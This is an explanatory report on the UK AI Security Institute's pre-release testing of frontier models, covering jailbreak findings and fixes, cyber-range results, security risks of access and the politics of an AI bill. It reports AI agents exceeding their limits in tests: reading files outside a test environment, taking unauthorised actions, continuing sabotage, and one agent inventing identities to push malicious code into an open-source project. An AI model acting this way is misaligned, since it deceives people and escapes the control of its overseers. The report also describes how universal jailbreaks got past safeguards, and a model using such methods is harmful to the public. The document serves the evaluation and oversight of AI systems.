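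A longer window helps only if the system stays reasonably stable. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, was partway through testing ChatGPT Agent when the product apparently changed. It began answering after a few seconds instead of first carrying out long chains of research, and its scores on some of the tests fell below those of the older o3. A tester who missed the change could have underestimated the new product's capabilities.

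Safeguards can also interfere with testing. OpenAI once applied its normal procedures for catching dangerous users to two days of its outside testers' traffic, and its staff banned every tester who was active in that time. It turned off such bans for AISI.

### Weaknesses found and fixed

When testers find a way past a system's safeguards, they report it, the company changes the system, and the testers try again. The table lists AISI's and CAISI's results separately where the companies report them separately.

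| System | Tester | Weaknesses | Company's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | AISI | Seven universal jailbreaks of the biological safeguards, over four rounds | Patched all seven; repair times not published | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changed the product and its enforcement of policy, and retrained filters; repair times not published | OpenAI |
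| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, give an attacker control of the computer the agent was using | Fixed both within one business day | OpenAI |
| Filters for Claude models, including Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI together | Several kinds, including universal jailbreaks; no total | Made targeted fixes and one redesign; repair times not published | Anthropic |

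The dozen or more reports probably include the seven jailbreaks, so adding the two figures would likely count those jailbreaks twice. OpenAI did not say how many of the reports concerned GPT-5 alone. AISI and OpenAI completed four rounds of attack and repair between May and July, or about three weeks per round at most.

Some of AISI's most useful findings came from testing the whole product. AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's system that let harmful material pass in or out without the filters checking it. Testing the filters alone would not have found these faults.

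The one-day repair often cited as a success of government testing fixed two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to the product but did its later testing after release. Its staff first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, then built an attack that worked about half the time. The flaws threatened people using the product, whereas AISI was looking for ways a user could get dangerous help from it.

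Outsiders can't tell how much of the work on Claude was British. Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" throughout its account, and the two institutes had planned to work together from the start. When the American institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute would give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British partner. NIST later attributed the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research, completed in partnership with AISI.

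Most of the weaknesses that Anthropic lists involved disguising harmful requests or misleading the filters about what they were reading. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic problem that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. This was probably more useful to the company than patching attacks one at a time. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically. When Anthropic published its account, the system had recently turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, and the company was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards.

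### Whether the fixes hold

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an online commentary, made a good objection to OpenAI's system card. It argued that because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses testers found, it was now unclear how hard it would be to find more. The system might have had only the seven jailbreaks that were patched, or AISI might have stopped looking after it found seven. OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It also promised in the card to give AISI the updated system for further testing, which suggests that AISI had not finished checking the fixes when the product went on sale.

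Two months later, OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many warnings in the process. A real attacker who did the same would probably have lost their account before succeeding. This is better evidence than a count of patches because it shows how hard an attack has become. However, the evidence covers only biological misuse, and it depends on OpenAI acting on the warnings.

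The results for cyber security in 2026 were much worse. In May, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. If the MP Charlie Maynard was right that AISI could not verify the final configuration, the retesting step failed for GPT-5.5.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact, and some worked for long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised more testing.

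The difference between the two years doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's safeguards got worse. Cyber security is harder to police, because much of what an attacker asks for is also what a defender needs. AISI had also gained another year of practice. In December 2025, the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly announced that safeguards were improving but that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable.

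A test that finds no serious problems can also mislead. The four private organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches, which could draw on more inside information, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyber attacks.

Companies can get some of these benefits without testing before release. The government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters before and after deployment, and OpenAI argues that ongoing work can be more useful than a single test before launch. Filters are separate from the model, so a company can update them at any time. But people can exploit a flaw until the company fixes it, and retraining a model is harder once customers rely on it.

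### What a government tester adds

A company's staff know its systems far better than outside testers do, and private testers also have expertise. OpenAI recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT Agent, and the private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 received much the same access as AISI. So AISI needs to offer something that a company can't get from its staff or from private testers.

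The most obvious advantage government testers could have is secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that they cannot share with a private firm. Anthropic praises government testers for their expertise in intelligence analysis. The clearest public example is American. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. There seems to be no public British equivalent. In its work on ChatGPT Agent, AISI used OpenAI's definitions and requests, and OpenAI mainly praised AISI's technical skill. However, if secret knowledge had been decisive, neither side would be likely to announce it.

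AISI is also more independent than a private tester, at least financially. A private organisation that hopes to work on the next launch has a reason not to upset the developer. AISI has no fee to lose, but it could lose its access, so it still faces some of that pressure. The published findings on GPT-5.6 are mildly encouraging. AISI reported that its jailbreaks were easy to find and that it expected more, and OpenAI published this in its system card.

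Experience with rival companies' models may be worth more to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can't see inside each other's filters, but AISI has worked on both. It can't pass one company's secrets to another, but its testers remember which kinds of attack tend to work. Private organisations can gain some of this experience too. FAR.AI, for example, judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in comparable ways.

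The best argument for using AISI is that it keeps finding weaknesses in safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Private testers were attacking the same safeguards, but AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. A company would want to know about these whoever found them, and the public pays for AISI's help.

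### Costs and security risks

The most certain burden on a company is staff time. Weekly or daily meetings, custom versions of the system and detailed documents all take time from engineers who understand the safeguards, and a company needs those engineers most just before a launch. Neither company has published an estimate of how many hours this takes.

Delay seems to have been a smaller problem than companies feared in early 2024. Neither of the 2025 accounts mentions a postponed release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks. Fixing the faults can cause other problems. OpenAI admits that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, can get in the way of legitimate users. AISI's findings can't account for all of that increase, but each new jailbreak gives a company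 a reason to make its filters stricter.

A report of a serious weakness from AISI also puts the company in an awkward position. If managers launch the model anyway and someone later exploits the weakness, there will be a record that they knew about it.

When they give access, companies worry most about losing their secrets. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access adds to different security risks, including theft of the model and an outsider's use of stolen passwords. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. The table shows some of their ratings.

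| Type of access | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals, including its weights | High | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |

Even access limited to sending prompts carries some risk, because someone who sends enough of them can use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Across all the risks in the paper, the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could remove the model's safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Weights shared with outsiders can also leak, as happened in 2023 when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing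 network.

These ratings are a rough guide, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The ratings cover private evaluators and independent researchers, not government bodies such as AISI. AISI can probably vet its staff more thoroughly than a small research group, but it is probably also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

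AISI doesn't normally receive weights, so an accident like Meta's is unlikely. Its testers do use versions with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI protects from theft with extra security controls. AISI also holds reports of working jailbreaks that the company may not have fixed yet. A leak of those reports would do immediate damage, even if no one stole a model. Models can also cause security problems during testing. In one AISI test, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

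Hurel and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures for most of these risks. The company can give testers only the access they need for their task, keep sensitive material in an environment that nobody can copy from, and make passwords expire automatically when the test ends. Both sides can vet staff, keep logs, and agree in advance how to report a breach and when to destroy data.

Some of these measures would be awkward for a government tester. If the company logs every session, it can see how AISI attacks its models. That helps the company repair its safeguards, but it would also let the company see any classified information a tester put into a prompt. AISI therefore can't make full use of its classified knowledge, the one thing private testers can't offer, unless it trusts the company's security as much as the company has to trust AISI's.

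## What companies gain in regulation, reputation and government business

Companies may also expect to earn goodwill by giving the government access to their models. Government testing could reassure customers, ministers could feel less need to regulate, and departments looking for an AI supplier would already know the company. These benefits are harder to trace than a patched jailbreak, because ministers are unlikely to say publicly that they favoured a company for cooperating.

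### How companies cite AISI's tests

In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists five measures of the model's hacking ability alongside "external cyber range testing from the UK AI Security Institute". A cyber range is a mock computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is better at hacking than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but worse than Mythos 5. It adds that the safeguards match those of Fable 5, except that they now permit one kind of work on software vulnerabilities.

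AISI supplied one of those measurements, while Anthropic interpreted them all and decided which safeguard to relax. The passage is consistent with this, but someone skimming it could easily think British officials had agreed with the whole assessment.

OpenAI reported AISI's jailbreaks in the system card for GPT-5.6, but didn't mention AISI in its summary for the next big launch. That summary, *Safety overview* (2026), introduced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and cited "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" without naming a tester. A company launching such a model would presumably mention a government tester if it thought the name would reassure people. Perhaps OpenAI believes that few of its readers have heard of AISI.

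Leaving testers unnamed can also mislead readers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. The company discloses in the model's system card that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw and read files outside its test environment during external testing. The partner was presumably not AISI, but a reader who remembered AISI from Anthropic's earlier cards could reasonably guess that it was.

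Google DeepMind's reply to the parliamentarians who complained about Gemini 2.5 is still the clearest case of a company using AISI's name as a defence. The reply, which came from a press office, omitted when AISI had received the model. Press statements probably reach more people than system cards do.

Outsiders can do little to check what a system card claims. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. The centre judged how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not evaluate the models directly.

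A reader could mistake "tested by" for "approved by", although AISI does not approve models. How often this happens is unknown, and there seems to be no evidence that any company has won a customer because of AISI's name. Companies could remove most of the ambiguity by adding a standard sentence to each card that says AISI does not certify models and gives the dates of its tests.

### The promised AI bill

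Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the aim that July in its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but did not include a bill to achieve it.

Labour first planned a short bill on large language models. The Guardian reported that the bill would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing, so access would no longer have been voluntary. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, chose to wait for a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which relayed The Guardian's report, put the delay at a year or more.

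A few weeks later, an MP asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory. The minister Feryal Clark answered on 8 July 2025 that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver the manifesto commitment. Clark also praised AISI's testing of models from the leading companies, but did not say whether the legislation would make such tests mandatory.

That promise lasted about five months. On 3 December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told lawmakers that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session of Parliament (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The government preferred narrower laws on issues such as children's online safety. The headline in Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) called the bill "scrapped", which went further than Kendall had.

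The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026), contained no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In September, ministers declined to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of "superintelligent" AI. They did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were open to narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

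By December 2026, two and a half years after the manifesto, the government had still not introduced an AI bill. It had instead moved towards regulating frontier AI through an October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting essential services.

### Whether cooperation helped to postpone the bill

The best evidence that it did comes from a debate on that cyber bill in February 2026. An MP had proposed amendments on AI risks to the part of the bill on reporting cyber incidents. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister's main objection was that the bill did not single out any technology. But the minister also assured MPs that the government was already reducing AI risks through its own expertise, "not least in the AI Security Institute", and the MP withdrew the amendment.

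AISI would know much less about the latest models if companies stopped sharing them. A minister was therefore able to cite their cooperation when resisting a new rule. The rule was minor, though, and the minister would probably have resisted it anyway.

Another sign is the science minister's remark that Britain might keep relying on voluntary agreements for testing, reported in MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*. The minister could hardly have suggested this if companies had been refusing to cooperate. But showing that cooperation delayed the bill would take more, such as evidence that ministers would have legislated sooner if companies had given less access, and nobody seems to have produced any.

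The timing also doesn't support the idea that ministers were rewarding good behaviour. When Labour won the election, Google and Anthropic had already let AISI test models before release, but the new government still promised to legislate. Kyle delayed the legislation less than three months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first showing it to AISI.

Developers also avoided regulation whether or not they cooperated. Meta and xAI, which Narayan did not include among the companies that give early access, avoided it just as Anthropic and OpenAI did. A company that cared only about avoiding a law could have let its rivals cooperate instead.

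Other explanations fit the dates better, and the strongest is relations with Washington. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, The Guardian reported that British ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with his administration. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) also attributed the government's caution to fear of committing to rules that might soon diverge from American priorities. The think tank was campaigning for a bill, so it had no obvious reason to excuse the delay.

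Copyright probably explains why the bill did not come back quickly. Once ministers had decided to deal with safety and copyright together, the safety measures had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries, which the short bill of 2024 would not have needed. A settlement still looked distant in January 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Kendall and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, admitted to a committee that month that there were still no "workable" arrangements for disclosing what companies train their models on and for letting copyright owners keep their work out of training.

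The government also wanted AI to raise economic growth. In January 2026 it published a progress report on its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which covers computing capacity, homegrown AI companies and access to data. According to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* (2026), the government counted 38 of its 50 commitments as met. Because the government measures its success this way, it would have a reason to avoid burdening AI companies even if AISI had never existed.

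At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan gave another reason not to legislate, refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The minister argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who called it an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain could be sued by the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid the training itself.

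A bigger weakness in the argument is that companies can train their models abroad and sell them in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that this took place in the UK. The same difficulty applies to the American models that AISI tests.

On this evidence, cooperation coincided with the delay and gave ministers a convenient argument for waiting, but there is no good evidence that it caused the delay.

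Access can also make regulation more likely. In late July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests of AI agents and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported these results while the government was considering whether to make testing compulsory. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

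Anthropic's contribution to AISI's work made it harder for the company to keep regulation away, if that was what it hoped to gain by cooperating. Pressure on ministers would have grown anyway after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that month. Still, a company that gives a government testers and a capable model can't be sure the results will favour it.

### Partnerships beyond testing

The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. AISI has a role in all three, but they are mostly about using and developing AI in Britain.

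Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a memorandum with the government, none of which obliges it to buy anything. Anthropic agreed with the government to explore how its Claude models could improve public services, and to share what it learns about AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI's memorandum covers possible uses in areas such as justice, security and education, and the company agreed to explore investing in British data centres. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools, planned an automated laboratory for materials science, and agreed to do safety research with AISI.

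Some government business has followed. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give ChatGPT to about 2,500 of its staff. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, starting with help for people looking for work.

Microsoft's agreement with AISI is narrower. It is a research partnership to study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* opens by reporting that Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to hand over models to the American and British institutes. But the only British agreement it describes is Microsoft's, so its details don't support that claim for the British institute.

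Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, promised that the work would lead to "safer, more secure products for our customers". She also argued that testing for threats to national security needs expertise that only institutions like AISI and CAISI have. This is flattering to AISI, and it also suggests to customers that Microsoft's models will get scrutiny that no private firm could provide.

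The government is expanding its use of frontier AI while AISI tests the models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that two pilots using frontier models had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and that the programme would expand. It also confirmed that AISI was evaluating the newest models. OpenAI and Anthropic will become more involved in government work through the credits they have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and scientists who build their methods around one company's models may find it hard to switch.

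None of this shows that sharing models with AISI wins contracts. The government has good reasons to want the best models whatever their makers' relations with AISI, and Microsoft was a major government supplier long before AISI existed. Cooperation probably helps by giving a company regular contact with officials and ministers, which smaller AI firms with no frontier models to test don't get through AISI.

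### Dependence and the movement of people

Critics worry that these ties make the government dependent on companies it may one day need to confront. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) points out that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and relies on American and Chinese ones. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, relative to the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

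Smith uses these figures to argue against new powers over AI companies. The figures also suggest why a minister might hesitate to upset a company, since a delayed release would leave British businesses and cyber defenders with older tools. But Britain depends on the American companies because it has no rival of its own, and it would still depend on them if AISI stopped testing. The partnerships add to this dependence as public services come to rely on particular suppliers.

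Another concern is that senior people move from government to the companies. Matt Clifford helped organise the Bletchley summit and later advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In the September letter to Narayan where she also raised the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote that this "creates a clear conflict of interest".

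Much of ARIA's research involves AI. Onwurah asked what would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information, even by accident, and who had assessed the conflict before the government let him keep both jobs. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. There is no evidence that either man favoured these companies while in government in return for a later job. Such moves matter even without a bargain, because an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to antagonise it.

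People also move from AI companies to AISI, and its testing would be much worse without recruits who have built frontier models. A long ban on moving between the two would protect AISI's independence but probably deter some of its best recruits. Stricter rules for ministers, senior advisers and the heads of public bodies would do less damage, because AISI doesn't need to hire them from the industry.

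Companies can reply that they earn whatever credit they receive by risking embarrassing findings. In the worst of AISI's July tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that block cyber attacks, so the results don't show how the model would behave for ordinary customers. The results were still embarrassing for Anthropic, and AISI published them.

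OpenAI also accepted unflattering findings in its card for GPT-5.6, but AISI was not responsible for all of the industry's expensive fixes. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It later added stronger protections for Astra, paused internal work that did not meet them, and began monitoring how the model uses tools when customers run it, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The hack was OpenAI's own accident, and the company's reputation would have suffered if it had done nothing.

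The case for Anthropic is stronger because AISI's test exposed the problem. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company admitted failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and tightened its containment and monitoring. In a later simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The company also paused some external cyber evaluations, which makes another escape less likely but gives outside testers fewer chances to find further faults.

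## What the government learns and what it can influence

Ministers have learned a great deal from AISI's tests about what AI models can do. The government also has influence if a company, a public body or another country acts differently because of what AISI found. There is less evidence of this influence, and most of it concerns things the government could do without a company's agreement, such as warning British organisations about cyber attacks.

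### What the tests told ministers up to spring 2026

AISI's broadest account of its findings is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which pools results from more than 30 models. Pooling helps because a single result can depend heavily on how the testers prompted the model. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, AISI found that month that models were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The second finding is more worrying for ministers, because someone trying to make a biological weapon needs practical help more than answers to test questions. AISI had also got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

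In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in Anthropic's Mythos line. AISI had built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route for an attacker to find. *The AI cyber race* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. A hacker using a model may be able to keep trying after failed attempts without being caught.

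AISI also gives models 95 hacking exercises at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The next best results were 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also completed a full simulated attack on a network. Ministers therefore learned within weeks that a second company had a model at about the same level as Mythos Preview.

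### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges and published the results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the range was meant to test whether a model could find its own way into a network whose designers had planned for attacks and had not planted a route in.

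*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that the security company SpecterOps helped build. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its design. The network had separate domains for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. Its task was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows computers in the research domain. AISI gave the models no instructions beyond this goal.

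| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The five hours cited in many headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. AISI was also struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

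The result has important limits. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

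The router mistake weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside, and AISI plans to test that separately in the next version. The mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. It also regards the successful results as a minimum, because human guidance or a larger budget could improve them.

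A private tester reached a milder conclusion about one of these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", as Zero Energy had some of its protections off. GPT-6 Astra also scored only 52% for evading detection in Irregular's tests, almost the same as Sol. Ministers can most safely conclude that the newest models can defeat respectable defences when nobody is monitoring the network, but that a good security team might still catch them.

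AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, gave ministers information that Irregular's network test would not have. Sol and Astra looked almost equally capable on Irregular's test, with scores of 94% and 100%, but Zero Energy separated them completely.

### Which findings needed special access

Companies give AISI earlier and deeper access to their models than customers get. Much of what ministers have learned depends on the deeper access, and with that access they could have learned it after release too.

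| Finding | What AISI needed from the company |
|---|---|
| Models beat PhD-level researchers on science questions | Probably nothing special for models already on sale, although refusals could hide some of what they know |
| Every system's safeguards could be broken | Nothing special in principle, though inside information makes the search quicker and more thorough |
| Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones | Anthropic's permission, since Mythos models go only to approved organisations |
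| AI agents took unauthorised actions in the tests of July 2026 | Models with their cyber filters off, but not early access, since both models were already out |
| GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy | A version with its cyber safeguards off, but not necessarily early access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy | The same, with early access needed only to learn it before the launch |

The main benefit of early access is time. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November, and AISI published its results two weeks later. A government that received the same version on launch day could have run the same test, but it would have learned the result later, and OpenAI could not have used that result when preparing the release.

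A few weeks' warning can be useful because it lets defenders patch old software and tighten passwords before attackers get hold of a new model, and gives ministers time to prepare advice. But the lead is short because rivals catch up quickly, as GPT-5.5 did with Mythos Preview. Early access is most useful for safeguards. Ministers would lose much less on long-term questions, such as how fast hacking ability is rising, if AISI only tested models after release, provided companies still supplied versions with reduced safeguards.

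Without those versions, AISI would struggle to repeat Zero Energy. OpenAI offers a more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users through a programme called Daybreak. A government without a special arrangement might therefore learn part of the answer by applying, but OpenAI decides who qualifies and still monitors how approved users use the model.

### The letter to Andy Burnham

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about their concerns. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. One of the MPs published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, the directors' main conclusion is that, unless something changes, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. They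 added that they remained "highly uncertain".

The other passage was about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement. The directors reported that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go.

Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement:

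- People must be able to control AI systems at every level, tell when something is going wrong, and intervene.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, with the benefits as large as possible and powerful models kept away from bad actors.

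On paper, this chain from AISI to the head of government is short. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced the rest of the response on the same day. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

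Most likely, Burnham's team had been preparing the announcement for some time and the letter gave it expert backing. The letter can't have caused all of this in one day. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He told the MPs that some in the industry had asked for intervention. Liam Byrne, the MP who raised the subject, noted that the principles echoed a report his committee had published a fortnight earlier. Burnham credited AISI along with the companies and other leaders.

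The prime minister also went further than the passages he quoted, telling the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed those words to AISI's letter, but the transcript shows that they were Burnham's own. AISI's *Technical primer*, from the same day, is more careful. It describes AI agents that write code and run experiments while people still set the research priorities, and it notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

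### How much of the letter depended on access

The passages that Burnham read out cite no particular test, so their basis has to be judged claim by claim.

Companies openly discuss using AI to build AI, so AISI would not need secret access to know about it. Testing a finished model reveals little about how much of the research behind it was automated. AISI could learn more by talking to the companies' staff, but a prime minister could do the same, as Burnham just had. The primer sets out what evidence would help governments and the public follow the trend, and AISI would hardly need to ask for it if testing already supplied it.

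AISI's view of safety techniques depends more on access. The Straits Times quotes the directors' warning that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". AISI has spent years attacking several companies' safeguards using inside information. It had also watched agents break their limits in July, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol continued sabotage in a small share of runs. AISI and the companies have published much of this work, so outsiders can now cite it, but producing it required access.

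The directors' central judgement is a forecast that capabilities could outpace control. Zero Energy supports the part about capabilities, at least for hacking. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. However, no test of a current model can establish whether people will control a future one, so the directors were right to stress their uncertainty.

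One of the most striking things Burnham told the MPs was that more AI-assisted cyber attacks had been reported to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The organisations under attack supplied that information, so the government would have had it even if AISI had never tested a model.

### Influence over safeguards

AISI most clearly influences the details of companies' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed faults that it found in 2025, which shows that companies act on its findings when a repair is practical.

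The evidence from November 2026 is more ambiguous. OpenAI told The Guardian that, after AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber security requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. AISI's test may not have been decisive, because OpenAI had its own reasons to tighten the safeguards. It had put the model in its "Critical" category for hacking ability, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. AISI's results supported that rating by showing that the model could plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. They may have stopped anyone at OpenAI from arguing for a lower rating, though there is no public evidence that anyone wanted to.

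### Fable 5 and the power to delay a release

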